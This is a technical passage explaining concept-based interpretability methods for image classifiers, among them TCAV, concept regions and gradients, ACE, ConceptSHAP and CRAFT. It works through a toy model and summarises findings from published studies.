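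The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can destroy sight, from photographs of the retina. The levels run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe), and doctors assign them by looking for signs such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment. At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to one that is irrelevant at that level. At level 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a sign that is more typical of level 2, which may explain why the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. A heatmap could have marked the same spots on the retina, but she would have had to work out which sign they represented.

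TCAV also gave the expected results for networks trained on pictures with added captions, where Kim and colleagues could independently check what each network relied on.

### Concepts without a straight direction

A CAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. This assumption fails at the toy model's input layer. The pixels of the striped images A and B average (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and so do those of the plain images C and D. No flat boundary can therefore separate the striped images from the plain ones. One layer later, a direction for the same concept separates them perfectly.

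Later layers don't always make a concept linearly separable. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training rewards the network for separating the four animals, but not for grouping the striped ones together. If the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

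Their solution replaces the direction with a region. A kernel function κ measures how close two sets of activations are, and the concept density at a point h is its average closeness to the n concept examples minus its average closeness to the n other examples:

ρ(h) = (1/n) Σ κ(h, concept example) − (1/n) Σ κ(h, other example)

The concept activation region is roughly where this density is positive. In practice, its boundary is the decision boundary of a support vector classifier with the same kernel. The region can have separate parts, one around the tigers and another around the zebras. The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

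Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how closely each score correlated with the proportion of each class that human annotators had marked as having the concept, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings and missed the curves in the digit 2. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR is more faithful to the true association between classes and concepts. But the comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR measures how often a concept is present, while TCAV measures whether the output responds to it. If the toy model's output were c alone, stripes would have no effect on it, but the striped images would still lie in the stripe region and the TCAR score would still be 1. Regions better describe what a layer encodes, but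 they lose the link to the prediction that the gradient provided. A linear classifier is also sometimes enough. In a prostate cancer example from the same paper, one recognised the five medical grades in a network's activations with 90–100% accuracy.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the derivative and let the concept curve. They treat the concept as a function s(x), such as the amount of stripe in an image, and usually obtain it by retraining part of the original network to predict concept labels. The concept gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in the concept, along the path that changes the concept most directly:

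CG(x) = ∇s(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖²

For the toy model, let s(x) = |x₁ − x₂|. At image A, the pixel gradients are ∇s = (1, −1, 0) and ∇f = (2, −2, 1), so CG = 4/2 = 2. At image B, the first two entries of each gradient change sign, and CG is again 2. This is the weight of |x₁ − x₂| in the model, computed at the pixel layer, where the CAV was zero.

The amount of stripe in the hidden layer is a + b, so a step of length 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 increases it by √2. The concept gradient measures the effect per unit of stripe, which is 2, while TCAV measures the effect per step, which is 2√2, or about 2.83. When the concept is linear, the two methods always agree on the sign and differ only by such a scale factor.

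The scale at which a layer stores concepts can reverse their ranking. Bai and colleagues give the example y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, in which x₁ matters ten times as much as x₀. Suppose a hidden layer stores x₀ at a hundredth of its size. A step of length 1 in that layer then corresponds to a change of 100 in x₀, so TCAV's sensitivity is 10 for x₀ and 1 for x₁. The concept gradient gives 0.1 and 1. In trained networks, different ways of scaling made almost no difference to their results, so the curvature of the concept seems to matter more in practice.

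The main test of the concept gradient used photographs of birds with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape. Each method scored the attributes for each photograph, and the test measured what share of the bird's actual attributes ranked in the top 30. On Inception v3 the share was 98% for the concept gradient and 73% for TCAV, and the gap was wider on ResNet-50. This again tests whether a method picks out concepts that are present. A network could recognise a species without using every labelled attribute, and a method that correctly gave the unused ones low scores would do worse on this test.

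### A different set of random pictures

Two analysts with the same model and the same striped pictures will get different CAVs if they draw different random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that one run may return a TCAV score of 0.7 and the next 0.5, which would change the conclusion from positive influence to no influence. They prove under mild assumptions that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models matched this rate.

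In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a slight change in the CAV flips its sign.

The problem appears if we add a fourth pixel to the toy model, x₄, for the brightness of the sky, which the hidden layer records but the output ignores. The true sky direction is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the true sensitivity is zero. In any finite sample, though, the sky pictures will contain slightly more or slightly less grass than the random ones. A grass difference of 0.02 tilts the CAV and gives every image a sensitivity of about 0.02, so the TCAV score is 1. A difference of −0.02 gives a score of 0. With a hundred times as many pictures, the typical difference shrinks to 0.002, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so the score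 is still equally likely to be 1 or 0.

Repeating the test solves this case, because the average over many runs settles near 0.5 and the t-test correctly finds no effect. Wenkmann and Garreau show that averaging s independent runs divides the score's variance by s, and they recommend many runs with a modest number of random pictures in each. For uses of the CAV itself, such as adding it to a model's activations to steer the model, they recommend computing it from a single large sample with the difference of means, which gave the steadiest vectors for a given amount of computation. Aslam and colleagues also trace much of the variation in TCAV scores to the choice of classifier, and their preferred alternative reduces to the difference of means when there are only two sets of examples.

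Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object to splitting the sample. Smaller batches give noisier vectors, which pulls the average score towards 0.5 even when the concept has a real effect. They would rather use all the pictures for one CAV and replace the abrupt jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve:

score = average over the class of Φ(κ · S(x)/τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of the sensitivity across possible samples of example pictures, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ controls how steep the curve is. A sensitivity far from zero, relative to its error, still counts as nearly 0 or nearly 1, while one close to zero counts as about ½. With a very large κ, the formula becomes ordinary TCAV. With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if the errors are normal and if positive and negative values were equally plausible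 beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average over s batches, and no larger variance.

For a concept with no effect, such as the sky, the probability version is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it will exceed 0.9 in one sample out of ten. The gentler setting stays closer to ½. In tests on ten attributes and ten classes of birds, Schnoor and colleagues found that it matched the average of five batches with less variance. However, the concepts' rankings hardly changed, so the new score adds little for an analyst who only wants to know which concepts rank highest.

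None of this corrects a direction that is consistently wrong. Suppose the plain pictures in the toy example are all of cows in meadows, with an average grass brightness of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The difference of means becomes (0.5, 0.5, −0.4), which partly means "less grass", and stripe sensitivity drops from 2.83 to 1.97. Adding more cow pictures would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, stresses that a CAV can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of pictures without the concept. The bird tests support this, since balancing the examples across species considerably changed the share of images with positive sensitivity for some concepts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a concept's score includes the effects of other concepts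 that tend to occur with it.

### Layers that disagree

The analyst must also choose a layer, and the answer may depend on the choice. Some differences between layers are real. The toy model has a perfect stripe direction in its hidden units, where the stripe detector sits, but none in its pixels. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks, where linear classifiers could recognise colours at every layer but recognised objects better in the later ones. Other differences come from the method. Wenkmann and Garreau cite findings that a CAV can depend on where in the picture the concept appears, much as one copyright tag ended up in two clusters of heatmaps.

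*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) merges the CAVs from all layers into one to try to remove the disagreement. It compresses each layer's vector to a common length, trains a small network to bring together the vectors that stand for the same concept, and fuses these into a single global vector. It then translates the global vector back into each layer and computes TCAV scores as usual. The table gives the average score for zebras across layers, with the standard deviation between layers in brackets.

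| Concept | GoogLeNet, TCAV | GoogLeNet, GCAV | MobileNetV2, TCAV | MobileNetV2, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.02) |

The layers' scores agree much better after fusion, but the fusion step explicitly penalises differences between them, so their agreement isn't evidence that the common score is right. On MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" scores slightly higher than "striped" for zebras both before and after fusion. Forcing layers to agree would also hide real differences between them, including which layer first forms a concept.

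Aslam and colleagues measured how much TCAV scores at the penultimate layer differ from those at earlier layers, across four types of network and five datasets. Agreement, defined as 1 minus the average difference between the scores, mostly stayed above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one and declined further back. They conclude that scores from the penultimate layer, which take far less computation, can be used in place of those from nearby layers. But an agreement of 0.75 allows an average difference of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to change the order of many concepts.

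### Pictures crafted to change the score

The weaknesses so far arise by accident, but someone could also exploit them. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) show that subtly altering the concept pictures can make an irrelevant concept look important or an important one look irrelevant, without changing the model. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues manipulated scores through the pictures that don't show the concept.

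He and colleagues tested whether a global vector resists such manipulation. At the attacked layer of GoogLeNet, the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, which would convince most readers that the network responds to dots. The GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The protection was weaker when averaged over all layers. TCAV rose from 0.46 to 0.75, while GCAV rose from 0.37 to 0.53, moving from below the neutral value to just above it.

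The t-test cannot detect altered concept pictures because every run compares the same concept pictures with new random ones. An auditor who receives a TCAV score from a company with an interest in the result would need the concept pictures as well as the model, and would do better to collect a new set.

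## Where do the concepts come from, and what do they leave out?

An analyst who tests the three-pixel stripe detector only for "striped" will learn that stripes raise its output, but not that grass does too. Like Network Dissection, other concept methods are limited to a list of concepts, which *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) calls their vocabulary. The analyst can build this list by collecting example pictures, take it from a dataset in which people have labelled concepts, or use an algorithm to search the model's activations for recurring patterns.

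Example pictures give the most freedom, since an analyst can test any idea that a few dozen pictures can illustrate. But each new concept takes work, and the method can find only what the analyst is already looking for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises both objections. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yeh, Kim and colleagues add that the choice of concepts may encode confirmation bias. Someone who expects a zebra classifier to use stripes will collect pictures of stripes, get a high score and perhaps look no further.

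### Borrowed labels

A labelled dataset saves the work of collecting pictures. The best known is Broden, which came with Network Dissection and has labels for almost 1,200 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. The analyst runs the trained model on these pictures, called the probe dataset, and looks for matches between the model's responses and the labels.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the result depends on the probe dataset. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, with two parts of Broden: ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103). Their simplest method was a regression that predicts the network's answer from the labels of what is in the picture. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

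| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, so the dog in the cornfield may reflect Pascal more than the network. Network Dissection also gave 60 of 123 hidden units very different labels depending on which dataset it used. It labeled one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

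For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts in each of the two datasets. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the vectors recognised their concepts well within their own datasets. Many directions can separate the same pictures, so the low similarity doesn't prove that the TCAV scores would differ. But it does show that a vector trained on one dataset can't represent the concept in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, though they concede that few labelled datasets are available.

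Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked how easily a network can learn the concepts. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the features of a standard image network, and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. For a dataset of bird species, the medians were 2.3% for the labelled attributes and 65.9% for the species. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. They doubt that a network recognises bathrooms by their screen doors if it can barely recognise screen doors, and they would allow only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That rule may be too strict, because a classifier can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer.

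A study with 125 participants examined how many concepts people can handle. One group received concept explanations and marked which of the listed concepts they could see in a picture. The explanations turned these marks into scores for four scenes, and the participants guessed which scene the network had chosen. Another group saw ten example pictures per scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per picture | Correct guesses |
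|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

When participants were asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. This limit is based more on preference than on performance, since people guessed about as well with 8 concepts as with 32. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

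### Finding concepts automatically

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, needs only a trained classifier and some pictures of one class. It has three steps:

1. **Segment.** ACE cuts each of 50 pictures into super-pixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures.
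2. **Cluster.** It enlarges each piece to the size of a normal input, fills the gaps with grey, and records the network's activations in a late layer. K-means then sorts the pieces into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations. ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each cluster, and drops clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures.
3. **Score.** Each remaining cluster serves as a set of concept pictures, for which ACE computes a TCAV score.

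Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes with the Inception-V3 network. To check that the clusters were coherent, they showed about 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. People chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. In a second test, participants chose a real cluster over random pieces 95.6% of the time, but they often disagreed about what the cluster showed. When they described it in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym.

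Other experiments tested whether the concepts affected the network's predictions. Deleting the five highest-scoring concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. This isn't very surprising, since the largest pieces can contain most of an object. A more striking test pasted pieces of a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank canvas. The network classified scattered patches of zebra skin as "zebra", and for 20 of the 100 classes it gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, although chance would be one in a thousand.

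ACE also found a cue that few people would have thought to test. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

ACE can find only concepts that occupy a patch of the picture, so it would miss the sepia tint of a "retro" photograph. It also favours common features. The copyright tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, which would be ten of the 50 pictures ACE uses. ACE would drop a cluster from so few pictures unless it had more than 100 pieces. It can also split what people regard as one concept, as when it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts.

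### How much do the concepts cover?

A list of ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still omit the one that matters most. Yeh and colleagues therefore measure a list's completeness, which is how much of the model's accuracy can be recovered from the concepts alone:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full model − chance accuracy)

The concept scores measure how closely the activations of each part of the input align with each concept's direction, with low values set to zero. A small network learns to turn these scores back into activations, and the later layers of the original model make predictions from these activations. Completeness is 1 if the predictions are as accurate as the original model's and 0 if they are no better than guesses.

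ConceptSHAP divides the total completeness among the concepts by Shapley value, which is the completeness each concept adds, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added. In a made-up example, a zebra detector is right 90% of the time, chance is 50%, and the list contains only stripes and grass.

| Concepts available | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| Stripes | 80% | 0.75 |
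| Grass | 60% | 0.25 |
| Stripes and grass | 86% | 0.90 |

Stripes add 0.75 if they come first and 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 if they come second, so their share is the average, 0.70. Grass adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its share is 0.20. The shares sum to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is accuracy that the two concepts don't provide.

ConceptSHAP can detect concepts that matter only in combination, while TCAV can miss them. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the output, but knowing both determines it, so ConceptSHAP gives each concept a score of ½. If a and b are 1 when their concepts are present and 0 when absent, the output is a + b − 2ab. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which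 is positive when b is absent and negative when b is present. In a class split equally between these cases, the TCAV score is 0.5, the value that indicates no effect.

Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that maximise completeness, with a penalty to keep them coherent and distinct. They tested this on synthetic pictures containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People identified all five from the examples the method returned, but three from those returned by ACE. In a classifier of film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The phrases closest to one concept contained words such as "worst" and "awful", and those closest to another contained milder negatives such as "not" and "even". A concept's share of completeness, measured by ConceptSHAP, need not match its effect on a given review. Adding the strongly negative phrases to reviews lowered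 the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding the milder ones lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the larger share, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps with weakly negative reviews, which the stronger words don't cover.

High completeness doesn't guarantee that the concepts' names are right. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that even scores along a random direction contain some information about the answer. A long enough list of meaningless directions could therefore be complete. The completeness measure also compares the reconstructed model's predictions with the true labels, not with the original model's outputs, so the two models could be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

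Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare outputs directly. They study methods that rebuild a layer's activations from the concepts, and prove that

error in the output ≤ L × error in the rebuilt activations

where both errors are root-mean-square averages over the inputs and L limits how steeply the rest of the model can respond to a change in the activations. A perfect reconstruction therefore loses nothing, whatever the concepts mean. They call this kind of completeness "model completeness", to distinguish it from the sum rule for attributions.

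### Complete and recognisable at once

Adding concepts tends to raise completeness but makes the list harder for people to use. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a method that aims to find concepts people recognise while keeping track of what the list omits. It changes each step of ACE. It replaces super-pixels with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines that people drew, so the pieces follow the edges of real objects. It carries a mask through the network and discards values that depend only on the hidden area, where ACE enlarges the pieces and fills the gaps with grey. It then turns each cluster into a small subspace of several directions instead of one.

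Everything in the layer that lies outside these subspaces goes into a remainder. If only linear operations follow the layer, the class score splits exactly into one part for each concept and one for the remainder. In the toy model, with stripes as the only concept, the plane of the two stripe units contributes 2 of image A's 2.5 points. An analyst would know that the remainder contributes the other 0.5, but not that it comes from grass. HU-MCD computes completeness from this split, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Yeh and colleagues.

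What the named concepts leave out can be important. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies models that predict through named concepts and an additional unnamed channel. On an animal dataset with an incomplete list of concepts, these models were more accurate than a linear classifier given the true value of every listed concept.

Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD on ten ImageNet classes with 41 participants. Each participant saw a picture with one region highlighted and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, the method HU-MCD builds on. ACE scored far below the 99% in its own intruder test, probably because concepts from one class are harder to tell apart. HU-MCD also did better than both when the researchers deleted or restored concepts in order of importance and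 measured the network's accuracy. Even so, participants considered only 67% of its concepts recognisable. HU-MCD also revealed an accidental cue by identifying human hands as a concept for "tailed frog", presumably because people hold the frogs up for the camera.

A language model can also supply the names. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research up to July 2023, found concepts taken from text only in models designed to use concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) applies such concepts to classifiers that are already trained. A language model generates 25 short descriptions per class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, then locates them in each picture. The method finds the pattern of activations that goes with each description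 and gives little weight to descriptions that don't fit.

On ImageNet, these named concepts scored 0.902 on a deletion test, against 0.939 for the best method with unnamed concepts, which can use directions that mean nothing to people. The score rose to 0.956 with 100 descriptions per class, but that is three times as many concepts as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. The language model also suggests concepts based on the class name, so it is unlikely to suggest a copyright tag for "horse".

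### Cues that nobody listed

A heatmap can be made without a list of concepts, because it scores every pixel, whatever the pixel shows. Gradient times input gives the grass in image A a score of 0.5 even if nobody thought to look for grass. People found the tag on the horse pictures this way, and had to recognise it only after the heatmap had marked it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this advantage by planting cues. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to X-rays of children's hands from the youngest age group and trained a network that then assigned most X-rays with the tag to that group. TCAV detected the tag when it was on the list of concepts, but otherwise the scores of the remaining concepts did not differ significantly from those of a normal network, so they did not reveal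 that the network relied on the tag.

Heatmaps marked the tag without needing a list of concepts, but only on X-rays that contained it. They also tended to give false alarms, marking the tag for a normal network that didn't use it. When the planted cue was a blurred background, neither heatmaps nor TCAV revealed it reliably, even though blur was on TCAV's list.

A mark on a heatmap is also of little use if the viewer doesn't know how to interpret it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. Participants who hadn't been warned about such cues didn't clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whether they were shown heatmaps or TCAV results. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected them. An analyst who notices a suspicious mark on a heatmap can therefore collect pictures that contain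 it, add it to the list of concepts and test it across the whole class.

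## Which concepts drove this particular prediction?

A TCAV score describes a whole class, so it can't show a doctor which signs led the network to grade a particular retina as level 4. The photograph's own concept sensitivity doesn't show this either. In the three-pixel model, image C, (1, 1, 0.5), has no stripe and gets all of its 0.5 points from the grass, but it has the same stripe sensitivity as the striped images A and B.

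A concept's contribution is the part of an output due to the amount of the concept in this input. The toy model's output is 2a + 2b + c, where a and b are the stripe units and c is the grass unit, so each unit's contribution is its activation times its weight.

| | A (striped) | B (striped) | C (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Stripe sensitivity | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Amount of stripe | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
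| Stripe contribution | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass contribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The amount of stripe is how far the activations extend along the stripe direction, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Multiplying this amount by the sensitivity gives the stripe concept's contribution to the prediction, just as multiplying a pixel's gradient by its value corrected the heatmaps of a linear classifier.

### Integrated gradients for a concept

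Amount times sensitivity is exact only where the rest of the network is linear. Elsewhere the gradient may be nearly flat at the image itself, or steep only for a moment. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, note that the same high sensitivity could go with a rise in the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.92. They therefore apply integrated gradients to the concept's direction. Integrated conceptual sensitivity is

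ICS(x) = [(h(x) − h′) · v] · ∫₀¹ ∇g(h′ + α(h(x) − h′)) · v dα

where h(x) is the layer's activations for the image, h′ is its activations for a baseline, and g is the rest of the network. The first factor is how much more of the concept the image has than the baseline. The second is the average sensitivity on the straight line between them. With a black image as the baseline, the toy model's stripe scores are 2 for A and 0 for C.

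Schrouff and colleagues tested the idea on a network trained to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, which it did with 100% accuracy on the test images. The bars were red or green, and colour was unrelated to orientation. The network's activations still encoded colour, and TCAV rated it as significant in two of the three layers, while the integrated scores did not. However, the new class score differs from TCAV in two ways, because it adds integration and also averages the sizes of the sensitivities instead of counting their signs. Colour's sensitivities were small, so averaging them without integration might have removed much of the false effect.

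The choice of baseline matters at least as much here as it did for pixels. Schrouff and colleagues propose several, and the toy model shows how differently they behave:

| Baseline | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 2 | 0 |
| The image minus a fixed amount λ of the concept | 2.83λ | 2.83λ |
| The image moved to the boundary between "striped" and "plain" | 1 | −1 |

The second baseline is attractive because the integral reduces to g(h(x)) − g(h(x) − λv), the drop in output when the analyst removes some of the concept, so the gradient method becomes occlusion. But it subtracts the same amount from every image, including images without the concept, and in a linear network the score is just sensitivity again. The third baseline is halfway between the striped and plain examples, so C's lack of a stripe counts as evidence against the class, which is reasonable but answers a different question.

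A fourth baseline, one at which a two-class model is undecided, has a stranger effect in the last layer. Schrouff and colleagues derive the score as

(cosine of the angle between v and the class's weights)² × (predicted probability − 0.5)

The only information this formula uses about the image is its predicted probability. If the toy model's output were a probability of this kind, stripes would get 89% of the credit for every image, even one the model classified entirely by its grass.

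A badly aimed concept vector can also distort a contribution more than a sensitivity, because the calculation of a contribution uses the vector twice. When the stripe vector was learned with cows in bright meadows as the plain pictures, stripe sensitivity fell from 2.83 to 1.97. With the same vector and a black baseline, the stripe contribution for A falls from 2 to 0.73, and the stripe contribution for C is −0.48, although C has no stripe.

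*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) also shows where in the image a concept appears. A convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps, each recording where one pattern occurs. The method averages the concept vector over positions to get one weight per feature map, then takes the weighted sum of the maps. The result is a concept map that is bright where the network recognises the concept, whatever class it predicts. The method then computes integrated gradients for every unit in the layer and sums these scores, giving most weight to feature maps associated with the concept and to places where the concept map is bright.

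The method keeps only positive scores, so it can't show that a concept counted against the class. The contributions of different concepts also shouldn't be added up, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" draw on many of the same units and each gets credit for them. Integrated conceptual sensitivity doesn't obey the sum rule either.

### Splitting the activations into concepts

Contributions can add up if the concepts themselves add up to the activations. CRAFT, the method that Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, introduced, looks for concepts of this kind. It starts with pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cuts random crops from them. It then factorises the activations of the crops:

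h(x) ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u_r w_r

Each w is a concept's direction, shared by all crops, and each u is the amount of that concept in one crop. Neither may be negative, so a concept can add to the activations but cannot cancel another concept's contribution. For a new picture, the program holds the directions fixed and solves for the amounts.

Factorisation tends to merge things that always occur together. If the analyst asked for two concepts from the toy model's images A and B, the only exact answer would be (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), each of which combines one kind of stripe with grass. Using crops reduces this problem because some crops show grass alone. If a concept is still hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts.

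To measure importance, CRAFT perturbs the amounts. It multiplies each u by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records how the output varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of this variation that would remain if all the other multipliers were fixed:

Sᵢ = E[variance of the output with all multipliers but the i-th fixed] / total variance of the output

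The Sobol index includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others. But it has no sign, and it exaggerates large contributions because variance grows with the square of the effect. In image A, stripes contribute 80% of the output and grass 20%, but their Sobol indices are 94% and 6%. Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance on more than 100,000 images, and the output fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score.

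The last step locates each concept in the image. The concept amounts, u, come from an optimisation, so there is no formula for them to differentiate. The implicit function theorem still gives the derivative of u with respect to the activations, and backpropagation extends it to the pixels. Any gradient method can then produce a heatmap for one concept.

For example, a ResNet50 network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. CRAFT marked the ground as "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and the legs of the spacesuit as "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. These names are a person's interpretation of example crops, but they make the mistake understandable.

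### Heatmap methods with concepts in place of pixels

CRAFT's Sobol indices rank concepts for a class. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) ranks them for one picture by treating the amounts u₁, …, u_r as the input, in place of pixels. The model then rebuilds the activations from these amounts and runs the rest of the network, so every attribution method from the first section applies unchanged. In this framework, TCAV uses the plain gradient, the oldest and crudest of these methods.

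In the penultimate layer, the only step left between the concepts and the class score is a weighted sum, so each method reduces to a short formula. We write kᵢ for the effect of one unit of concept i on the score.

| Method | Score for concept i |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | kᵢ |
| Gradient times input | uᵢkᵢ |
| Occlusion (set the amount to zero) | uᵢkᵢ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | uᵢkᵢ |
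| RISE (average output over random masks that keep i) | ½uᵢkᵢ + a constant |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient under noise) | 0 |

The first row measures sensitivity and the next three measure contribution. RISE's constant is the same for every concept, so it produces the same ranking. Fel and colleagues prove that, in this layer, gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE all achieve the best possible results on three tests, which remove or restore concepts and compare the output with the scores. It therefore makes no difference on these tests which of the four the analyst picks.

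The methods give different scores again in earlier layers, where concepts can interact. Suppose a detector requires both stripes and a horse's shape, so that its output is u₁u₂, and both amounts are 1. Occlusion and gradient times input each give both concepts a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients gives each concept ½. In a ResNet50, results on all three tests were generally better in later layers. This favours the penultimate layer, although concepts that the network has merged by then can no longer be separated.

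All these guarantees concern the rebuilt activations. On the ResNet50, the factorisation that CRAFT uses had a relative error of 0.57, so the concepts left out much of what the layer contained.

With a list of each concept's contribution to each picture, the analyst can summarize the whole class and still examine individual cases. Fel and colleagues call a concept prevalent if it is often the most important one, and reliable if the network is usually right in those cases. For "lemon", peel texture was the top concept in 90% of pictures. When the top concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The analyst can also use the lists to explain errors. The network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

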